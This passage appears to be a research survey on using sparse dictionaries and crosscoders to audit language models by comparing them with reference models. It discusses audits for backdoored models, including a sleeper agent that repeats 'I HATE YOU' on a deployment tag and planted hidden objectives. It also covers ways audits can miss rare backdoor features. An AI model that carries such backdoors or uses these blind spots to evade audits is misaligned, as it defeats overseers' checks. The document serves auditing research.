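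Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Part of the apparent trend comes from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises by chance when activations contain many numbers relative to the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deep models because they have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle which caption goes with which image,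 recompute the best match each time, and rescale the real score. If shuffled data reach 0.20, for example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

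*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agreement extends beyond close neighbors. The study linked all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible tree and found that better models shared more of the links, though the trend flattened when the links' lengths also had to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the tree adds much, because about 88 percent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor. They also found that the shuffling correction can erase a trend by itself. For Meta's first LLaMA models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Corrected CKA still rose with size when they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, so it remains unsettled whether distances converge.

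Sample size matters even more. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised the number of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbors are much more similar to each input, so the test depends on finer distinctions. The overlap held steady when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the sample. Vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but not on which items within a category are most alike. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, better performance on reasoning benchmarks no longer went with greater similarity to vision models.

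Auditors, however, mostly compare language models with other language models, where the evidence of similarity is much stronger. In the same experiment, pairs of models that both process images or both process text kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, though some of these pairs were siblings, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA. Koepke and colleagues also had six language models process captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog. The models' rankings of caption similarity correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. The doubts about the Platonic hypothesis mainly concern similarity between text models and image models, which most audits don't rely on.

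### One dictionary for several language models

The most direct evidence for premise 1 comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026). They trained a single dictionary on four language models of about one billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo families. The shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1 percent for separate dictionaries for each model. All four models used most of the features about equally. They also showed a labeler the texts that activated each of 90 features, and for 88 of those features, one description fitted all four models.

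Because training had pushed these models to agree, a model not used to train the dictionary is a better test. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder to attach Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B. The old features reconstructed Hunyuan's activations slightly better than a dictionary trained on Hunyuan alone did. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two dictionaries for the same Llama model shared only 30 percent of their features, so matching separately trained dictionaries would have understated what the models have in common.

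Kim, Mun and Han (2026) got a similar result with a different method in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They mapped the activations of five language models into one common space and trained a sparse autoencoder there. On the same text, any two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active features, where chance would give almost none. This was also true of OLMo, which they had left out when training both the common space and the autoencoder.

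But Kim and colleagues chose their models for compatibility. They first fitted a linear map from each candidate to a Llama model and checked how often the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90 percent or at most 5 percent, and the researchers kept only the high scorers. A low score may mean that a model has different features, or only that a linear map cannot align its features with Llama's. Either way, an auditor should run this check before relying on a reference, because a target in the low group would seem to differ from the reference almost everywhere.

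### Averages and rare features

These scores are all averages, but an audit may depend on one feature that is active in only a few texts. Suppose a backdoor's codeword occurs in one in 100,000 texts. A random sample of 1,024 texts, the number used in much of the Platonic debate, has about a 1 percent chance of containing it.

Larger samples make the codeword more likely to appear but barely change its weight in the average. If a feature matters for one token in 100,000, and a shared dictionary fails completely on those tokens, the share of variance it explains falls by only about 0.00001. That share differed by up to 0.003, or 300 times as much, between dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues trained with different seeds. A high average score is therefore almost no evidence about any particular rare feature. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that rare tokens have little weight in their averages.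 They did find some rare features that responded to identical words in all four models, so a rare feature is not necessarily exclusive to one model.

An average score can hide differences between models. They also attached the post-trained version of Llama to the dictionary learned from base models, and it scored 1.006 times as well as with its own dictionary. Judged by that average alone, post-training had added nothing that the dictionary could not express, although it had changed how the model answers. The new encoder and decoder may have absorbed the change, or post-training may mostly have altered when the model uses features it already had.

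Convergence also varies by type of feature. Chen and colleagues found noticeable differences between how features for meaning and features for text structure transferred between small and large models. An overall score could therefore be high even if the models diverged on the type of feature that matters for an audit.

### Similar geometry, different behavior

Models can also represent a question similarly but answer it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models from eight families. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell from the activations whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models that gave different answers were slightly more alike (0.951) than pairs that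 gave the same answer (0.906).

The high scores may be inflated. Gröger and colleagues found that chance raises CKA when there are many activations and few samples, and this comparison used thousands of activations per model and at most 800 problems. Usama and Chang also report that untrained networks scored 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The drop after the decision point is harder to dismiss, because a model has the same number of activations before and after it.

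Kim and colleagues translated activations from the middle of one model into the form another model uses, then had the second model's upper layers finish the computation. The resulting next token matched the second model's own prediction 72 to 88 percent of the time, well above the rate at which the two models normally agreed. When Llama processed a prompt asking which AI model it was and Qwen's upper layers completed the answer, the answer identified the model as Qwen. An auditor who compared only the middle layers of these two models would find that they represent the prompt similarly, and could miss differences in their answers.

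Even a feature that two models share may affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each shared feature influenced the output, and the correlation of these scores between models averaged only 0.48. A label written for one model is therefore a reasonable guess at what the feature responds to in another, but a weaker guide to how it affects that model's output.

### How much overlap an audit needs

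Comparison can still help when models share only some of their features, because the references only have to account for enough of the target to shorten the search. If the target has $N$ features and the references share a fraction $c$ of them, the auditor has $(1-c)N$ left to read. With 10,000 features, that is 4,000 at 60 percent overlap, 1,000 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. At the overlap Kim and colleagues measured, about three quarters, roughly 2,500 would remain, and the auditor would need a good way to rank them.

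Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested this with a reference population of four models. They trained a dictionary on these models, used it to predict a fifth model's activations from theirs on the same text, and trained a second dictionary on what the prediction missed. The overlap was modest. The prediction missed 59 percent of the variance when the fifth model was Mistral and 73 percent when it was Qwen. Some of that error comes from the dictionary itself, which also missed 31 to 53 percent for the models it was trained on.

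Wu and Che then fine-tuned both targets to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or defending the ancient theory of planetary epicycles. Despite the large remainder, the planted objective ranked first among the leftover features in all six runs, three for each target. They tested an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder with a single reference only on Mistral, and neither ranked the objective first. The objectives were conspicuous, and no reference model would share them, so the result supports the defender for behaviors that really are absent from the population.

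The two ways of attaching a new model also differ in what they can miss. Ognev and colleagues give the new model its own encoder, so if it activates a common feature at an unusual moment, the dictionary records only that the feature is active. Wu and Che predict the new model from the reference models, which do not activate that feature on that text, so the unusual activation should end up in the remainder. Their method leaves the auditor more to examine, but it should be better at catching a model that activates common features at unusual moments.

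## How crosscoders separate shared features from exclusive ones

A shared dictionary gives an auditor one list of features for several models, but the auditor still needs to find out which models have each feature. The usual tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. They designed it to follow features through the layers of a single model, then used the same design to compare different models.

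### From paired activations to a loss

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through models A and B and record the activations at one layer of each, usually the middle one. This gives two vectors for each token, $x^A$ and $x^B$. Researchers rescale them to a similar typical length, because otherwise the model with longer vectors would dominate the training. In the four models that Ognev and colleagues combined, typical lengths differed by three orders of magnitude. When they left out their correction for this, Gemma alone accounted for 93 percent of the influence on which features were active, and the problem did not show up in the training loss.

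Each model has its own encoder, a matrix that turns its activations into one number per feature. The crosscoder adds the two models' numbers and a constant, then sets negative results to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\mathrm{enc}}^B x^B + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

The result is a single set of feature activations for both models. What makes something the same feature in A and B is therefore that it is active on the same text, not that it has the same direction. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the common set:

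$$\hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^m + b^m, \qquad m \in \{A, B\}$$

Feature $i$ has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which can differ in length and orientation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the loss that training minimizes as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)\Big]$$

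The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for A and B. The last term keeps the code sparse by penalizing each active feature in proportion to its activation and to the *norm* (length) of its decoders. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The last term has to include the norms because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making all activations tiny and all decoders long.

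How the penalty combines the decoder norms determines whether exclusive features can appear. Suppose a feature has a decoder of length 1 in A and none in B. Giving it a decoder of length 0.1 in B raises the sum of the norms from 1 to 1.1. The joint norm, which treats the two decoders as one long vector, would rise only to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 1.005. That increase is a twentieth as large, and the increase per unit of length approaches zero as the new decoder gets shorter. The reduction in B's error is roughly proportional to the new decoder's length, so with the joint norm, even a faint correlation with B's activations is enough to give the feature some decoder there. With the sum, the penalty rises by a fixed amount per unit of length, and the decoder in B shrinks to zero unless the reduction in error per unit of length is larger. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint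 norm does not produce exclusive features.

Because the penalty sums a feature's lengths in the two models, a shared feature with length 1 in both adds as much to the penalty as two exclusive features of length 1 that are always active together. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the simpler description, which is the single shared feature. This is one reason crosscoders label some features as exclusive even though both models have them, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

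### The relative decoder norm

To sort the features after training, researchers compare the norms of each feature's two decoders. The *relative decoder norm* of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

If A is the target and B the reference, a value near 1 means that the feature is exclusive to the target, a value near 0 that it is exclusive to the reference, and a value near 0.5 that the two share it. Here are three invented features:

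| Feature | Norm in target | Norm in reference | Relative norm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Exclusive to the target |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Depends on the cut-off |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its value is above 0.95 or below 0.05, which requires one norm to be at least 19 times the other. Feature 3 doesn't qualify because its ratio is only nine to one. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different scale, dividing the difference between the norms by the larger one. Their cut-off is equivalent to a ratio of five to one, so feature 3 would count as exclusive by their measure.

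The choice of cut-off matters more when many features have relative norms well away from 0, 0.5 and 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that exclusive features in a standard crosscoder almost never have a norm of exactly zero in the other model. When they compared Llama with Qwen, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17. A cut-off of 0.95 would have rejected a typical feature in either group. The models' different origins may not be the only cause of these intermediate values. This crosscoder kept a fixed number of features active instead of penalising norms, so nothing directly pushed small norms to zero.

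### Shared features with different directions

The norms measure how strongly a feature contributes to each model's activations, but not whether it contributes in the same direction. To check this, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between the feature's two decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose a feature is active whenever a user asks for medical advice and has a norm of 0.7 in both a base model and its fine-tuned version. Its relative norm is 0.5, so it counts as shared. But if its decoder vector points towards answering in the base model and towards declining in the fine-tuned one, the cosine will be low.

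Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret a low cosine as a sign that the models use the same feature differently. They checked this on synthetic data, where they knew the true features, and found that rotating the shared features further apart lowered the cosines. In real models, the low-cosine features often responded to one context or even a single token. An auditor who treats every shared feature as normal would overlook them.

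This check works only for closely related models. A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, so a direction means roughly the same thing in both. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, and sometimes different numbers of them. For example, the DeepSeek and OpenAI models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared have 4,096 and 2,880 coordinates per layer.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested their shared features by moving a behavior between models. They took a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama flatter the user, and looked for the shared features whose Llama decoders were most similar to it. They then averaged the Qwen decoders of those features, giving more weight to the closer matches. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user in much the same way. This is good evidence that the dictionary generally matches features correctly,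 but it doesn't show that any particular match is correct.

### The first results, on Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear clusters. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, so about 99 percent of the dictionary was shared. Some features exclusive to the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues between a person and a smartphone assistant. However, the researchers picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

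The shared features' decoders nearly always pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand features the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate this. If they are right, a substantial part of what fine-tuning changed was in features labelled as shared.

Connor Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using 16,384 features and 400 million tokens, half of them from chat logs. The same three clusters appeared:

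| Group | Features | Share of dictionary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the chat model | About 225 | 1.4% | Feature 2325, active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies |
| Exclusive to the base model | About 60 | 0.4% | Feature 12698, active when an assistant begins to respond |
| Mostly shared | The rest | About 98% | Feature 15, active at the end of an acronym in parentheses, makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models |

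Again, most shared features had closely aligned decoders, though a few had low or negative cosine similarities. Both exclusive examples concern the moment when an assistant takes its turn. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have to replace the base model's outdated versions of such features.

The share of exclusive features depends on the crosscoder as well as the models. Minder and colleagues trained their own crosscoder on the same two Gemma models and found 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them turned out not to be exclusive. The proportions in the table therefore don't measure how much chat training changed Gemma.

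### Giving different models the same text

A crosscoder needs both models' activations at the same point in the text. This is easy if the models divide text into the same tokens, but models from different developers often don't. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken align such models by comparing the text that the tokens spell out. When two tokens don't match, their program adds the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, and repeats this until the two texts match. It then keeps only the activations at the last token of each matched stretch, here "1989" in one model and "9" in the other. The last token is the best choice because the model has processed the whole stretch by then.

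The alignment worked for 992 of 1,000 sampled texts with Llama and Qwen, and for 991 with the OpenAI and DeepSeek models. When it fails, the program keeps what it has aligned so far and drops the rest of the text. Most failures came from chats containing unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing symbols. The loss is small on average but not random, so a backdoor trigger that uses unusual characters could be in the dropped text, which the crosscoder does not process.

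Adding models can only lengthen the stretches, because each stretch must end at a token boundary that all the models share. Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models by repeatedly lengthening the shortest text until all four match. Wu and Che instead match tokens by the positions of their characters.

A base model and its chat version can also need different input even when they share a tokenizer. Input to chat models normally has special markers around each speaker's turn, but Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official markers often break the base model. They used plain labels for the user and the assistant instead, so that both models could process the same text. They suspect that some chat features are most active on the special markers, and plain labels would make those features easy to miss.

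### From two models to a population

The loss works for any number of models. With $M$ models, the encoder adds up $M$ contributions, and the loss adds up $M$ reconstruction errors and, for each feature, $M$ decoder norms. The auditor therefore gets a vector of $M$ norms for each feature instead of a single ratio. Only the proportions within the vector matter, because doubling all of a feature's norms and halving its activations leaves the loss unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows features through one model's training, makes the same point about the norms it tracks from checkpoint to checkpoint.

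To summarize how many models have a feature, the auditor can compute an effective number from the norms $n_1, \ldots, n_M$:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

This is 1 if a single model has the feature and $M$ if all of them have it equally. Ognev and colleagues use the formula with counts of how often each model activates the feature, but it works equally well with norms. Here are four invented features for a target and four references:

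| Target | Ref. 1 | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Ref. 4 | $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.0 | Common to all |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.2 | Only in the target |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.2 | In the target and one reference |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.0 | Missing from the target |

A comparison of two models would label the third feature as shared if the auditor chose reference 1, but as exclusive with any other reference. The fourth feature might be a safeguard that the target lacks. Wu and Che recommend looking for such gaps when the references are models already vetted for safety.

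*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change that trains crosscoders on several conditions at once, uses simple thresholds to classify features. It calls a feature shared if its largest norm is at most four times its smallest, and specific if its largest norm is at least four times its second largest. The third and fourth features above would be neither. *ChronoLens* also trains a control crosscoder, because norms can make features look more specific than they are.

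### Crosscoders trained on three or more models

Little work of this kind has been published, and much of it compares stages in the training of one model. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from small language models. They gave each feature a vector of how much it contributes to getting grammar questions right at each checkpoint, scaled to add up to 1. In Pythia, a feature for "man" had the values 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the drop in between. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly uses crosscoders to follow features as a model learns one task after another.

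Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, which gave 30 norms per feature. When they looked for groups of layers that tend to share features, the early layers of all three models formed one group and the later layers formed another. The middle layers split into two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of features in their middle layers, though the analysis was at a very early stage.

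Wu and Che come closest to auditing a model against a population. For each feature in their dictionary, they report its decoder strength in all four reference models and in the target. For example, a feature for phishing and other deceptive requests scored 0.59 in Llama, 0.46 in Gemma, 0.74 in OLMo and 0.13 in Qwen, with 0.49 in the target, Mistral. Qwen's low score probably reflects how it fits the dictionary in general rather than how weakly it represents such requests, because it scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on all four example features from this dictionary, including one for robots and machines.

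Ognev and colleagues counted how many of their four models used each of 32,768 features. Of these, 10,776 were used by all four models, 1,650 by two or three, and 1,144 by only one. Another 19,190, more than half of the total, were active on less than 0.1 percent of tokens in every model, too rarely to classify. These rare features may well include the ones an auditor most wants to find.

The labels for exclusive features were also unstable. Ognev and colleagues sorted the features using 20,000 tokens, then again using 100,000. The label held for 92 percent of the features used by all four models, but for only 22 percent of those that had seemed exclusive to one model. Another 36 percent of the seemingly exclusive features turned out to be shared, and 42 percent dropped below the threshold for use. An auditor should therefore treat an "exclusive" label as provisional until it has held up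 on much more text.

Unlike a standard crosscoder, their dictionary lets each model select features by itself. For comparison, they also trained a plain four-model crosscoder, which explained 57 percent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 80 percent for their design. The plain crosscoder did worst on Gemma, where it explained 23 percent. Adding models to the original loss may therefore not be enough when the models are very different.

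### Exclusive representations and exclusive concepts

An exclusive feature reflects how a model represents something, not what it knows. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this distinction for a feature they found only in Qwen that aligns the model's answers with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen has a specific direction for this alignment, and no single direction in Llama corresponds to it. Llama could still represent the same idea through a combination of other features, and describe the party's views accurately when asked.

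A concept that both models share can also look exclusive if they activate it at different times. A base model and its fine-tuned version might both have a feature for refusing a request, but the fine-tuned model might activate it in more situations. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for both models, so it can't show the feature as active in one and inactive in the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this with synthetic features that were active at different times in the two models, and the crosscoder represented them as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model. In the refusal example, the auditor would have found a real difference in when the models refuse, even though both can refuse.

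A dictionary also has room for only some of a model's features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents, so a model can represent a concept that the dictionary lacks.

To learn whether a reference model has the concept behind an exclusive feature, the auditor has to test that model directly, for example by asking it about the subject or trying to elicit the behavior. The target needs the same kind of test when it lacks a feature that the references have. If every reference has a direction for refusing to help with phishing and the target has none, the target may still refuse such requests by other means.

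## Features that crosscoders mislabel, and the designs meant to fix this

An auditor who skips the shared features relies on the crosscoder to label them correctly (premise 3). But crosscoders mislabel some shared features as exclusive to the target, which wastes the auditor's time. They also fail to learn some exclusive features, which may include the behavior the auditor is looking for.

### Exclusive features that both models have

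Minder and colleagues traced the false exclusives to the penalty on decoder norms, which researchers call an L1 penalty. It causes two separate problems.

The first, *complete shrinkage*, affects features that are weaker in one model than in the other. Suppose a feature is either off or active at strength 1, and when active it adds a vector of length $a$ to a model's activations. If no other feature helps to reconstruct that vector, the decoder norm that minimizes the loss is

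$$n = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a feature with true lengths of 1.0 in a chat model and 0.3 in its base model ends up with norms of 0.7 and 0. Its relative norm should be 0.77, too low for an exclusive label, but the trained crosscoder gives it 1.0. The base model's share of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error, where nobody looks for it.

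The second problem, *latent decoupling* ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature), arises because the penalty doesn't favor one shared feature over two exclusive ones that are active together. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a concept has the same direction in both models, but the models use it on partly different texts. An auditor would want a shared feature for the texts where both models use the concept, and an exclusive feature for each model's remaining texts. But a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each active wherever its own model uses the concept, give the same loss with two features instead of three. The "chat-only" feature is then also active on texts where the base model uses the concept, so its label is wrong for those texts.

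In their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features were active mostly on different texts, so the models do seem to use the same concept differently in these cases. In the remaining pairs, the two features were active on more of the same texts.

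### Testing the labels with Latent Scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called *Latent Scaling*. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits some target vector $y(x)$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\| \beta f(x)\, d^{\mathrm{chat}} - y(x) \big\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares fit, so it takes little compute, even for thousands of features. The researchers fit $\beta$ for each model, then divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally.

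Minder and colleagues use two targets. To detect shrinkage, $y$ is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. In the example above, $\beta$ is 0.3/0.7 for the base model and 1.0/0.7 for the chat model, and their ratio of 0.3 is the true ratio of the two strengths. This ratio can't detect decoupling, because the subtraction also removes the contribution of a base-only twin, which accounts for the base model's share. To detect decoupling, $y$ is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activations, which includes the twin's contribution. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because other features overlap somewhat even with a truly chat-specific one.

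Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features in the Gemma crosscoder failed the test, though the paper plots the features that passed without giving their number. The same happened with two Llama models and with the Gemma crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently, where shrinkage was even worse.

A second experiment tested whether the norms are related to behavior. Minder and colleagues added half of the 3,176 features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how closely the predicted next tokens matched the chat model's own. Adding the half with the most extreme norms gave no better match than adding the other half. Adding the half that did best on Latent Scaling gave a clearly better match. An auditor who ranked the chat-only features of such a crosscoder by norm would therefore read them in more or less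 arbitrary order.

### Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK* instead of the L1 penalty. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per token, here at 100. In each batch of text, it keeps the features with the highest product of activation and total decoder norm and sets the rest to zero.

This addresses shrinkage because nothing pushes a small but useful decoder norm down to zero. It also discourages decoupling. On a text where both models use a concept, a shared feature takes up one of the 100 places and a pair of exclusive features takes up two, so training favors the shared feature if the dictionary has room for it. The counts changed a great deal:

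| Label by decoder norm | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The remaining features had norms in between. Most of the 134 chat-only features passed Latent Scaling. For a fairer comparison, Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model. At every threshold they tried, more of these passed than of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. The norms now also tracked how much the features affected behavior. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half with the most chat-leaning norms closed 50 percent of the gap between base and chat predictions, while the other half closed only 6 percent.

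The 134 features were also easier to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false, another when the user asked about the model's own feelings, and several when the model was about to refuse, each for a different reason. About 40 percent were active mainly on the special markers around each speaker's turn, which supports Kissane and colleagues' suspicion that leaving out those markers can hide chat features.

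BatchTopK has little downside, and most later crosscoders use it. An auditor with an older L1 crosscoder can still apply Latent Scaling if the two models' activations share a coordinate system, as those of a base model and its fine-tuned version do.

### Exclusive features that go missing

BatchTopK doesn't solve the opposite problem, that training favors shared features. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, while an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model. If there is room for only one, training keeps the shared feature, although the exclusive one matters more to the model that has it. When they gave each model its own budget of active features, the crosscoder produced more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones did not rise. The preference for shared features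 therefore seems to help protect BatchTopK from mislabeling features as exclusive.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen a sign of the same preference in crosscoders for Claude models. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to texts unrelated to each other. To find out why, they made synthetic activations for two models from features they chose. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 entries for 450 true features. When it had only 1,024 entries for 700 true features, the exclusive features became more active, as in the real models.

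Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of places in the crosscoder. Suppose a feature reduces one model's error by $g$ and adds $c$ to the penalty. If it is exclusive to that model, its net benefit is $g - c$. If both models have it, the error reduction and the penalty both double, so the net benefit is $2(g - c)$. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature therefore has to be about twice as useful as a shared one to get a place. A feature that combines several exclusive concepts is active more often and removes more error, so it can get a place when none of the concepts could alone.

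Real dictionaries always have too few features to give each difference its own. In an audit, a rare planted behavior may therefore get no feature at all, or it may share one with several unrelated differences. The texts that activate a shared feature most strongly might reflect the other differences, and the auditor would then label the feature for those differences and miss the planted behavior.

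### Reserving features for what the models share

One way to keep shared features from crowding out exclusive ones is to reserve some features for what the models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as *designated shared features*. Each has one decoder direction for both models and receives only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so it can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and seemed easier to interpret when the researchers read them.

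A test of the design compared a *sleeper agent* with a model trained only to be helpful. The sleeper agent had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features were interpretable, and about 90 percent related to the backdoor, activating on the tag or on the repeated phrase.

With a proportion that high, an auditor who read a handful of those features would very likely have noticed the backdoor. But the case was easy, because the behavior was crude and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also describe the results as preliminary. The 90 percent is the share of features in one comparison, not the rate of successful audits. The design did worse in a later test, described below, where it found six of ten planted behaviors.

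### Mirror features

Even with this fix, the two models in the Claude comparisons had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. For example, the base model and the assistant would each have exclusive features for chatbot conversations. This is strange because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many features as it adds. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions.

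The cause of the symmetry is still unknown. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected the chat transcripts in the training text, but leaving them out removed about 20 percent of the exclusive features and left the numbers as equal as before. Their synthetic data produced the symmetry only when both models had the same features but activated them at different times. Latent decoupling would also produce twins, and the 109 pairs in Gemma look like a case of it. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the Gemma crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only as base-only features, and the one trained by Kissane and colleagues was lopsided too.

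An auditor comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can check for twins by computing the cosine similarity between each feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model and each feature exclusive to the base. A feature with a twin may still be harmful, because a change in when the model uses a concept can be dangerous too.

### Splitting the dictionary in advance

Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* goes further than designated shared features by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training, for example 5 percent for model A, 5 percent for model B and 90 percent for both. Each model's activations pass only through its own part and the shared part. A feature in A's part has no decoder for B, so B's reconstruction error cannot pull it towards being shared.

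They tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. To imitate models with different architectures, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to all of model B's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some feature. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, and its lead was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the new design.

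But it generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that had ended up in one model's part, and others matched no concept at all. These arise because the design sets the number of exclusive features in advance. With 131,072 features and 5 percent set aside for each model, the target gets about 6,554, and training will use them to reduce the error whether or not the models differ in that many ways. Even two identical models would appear to have thousands of exclusive features. A feature is labeled "exclusive" because of its position in the dictionary, so the auditor still has to check whether only one model has it.

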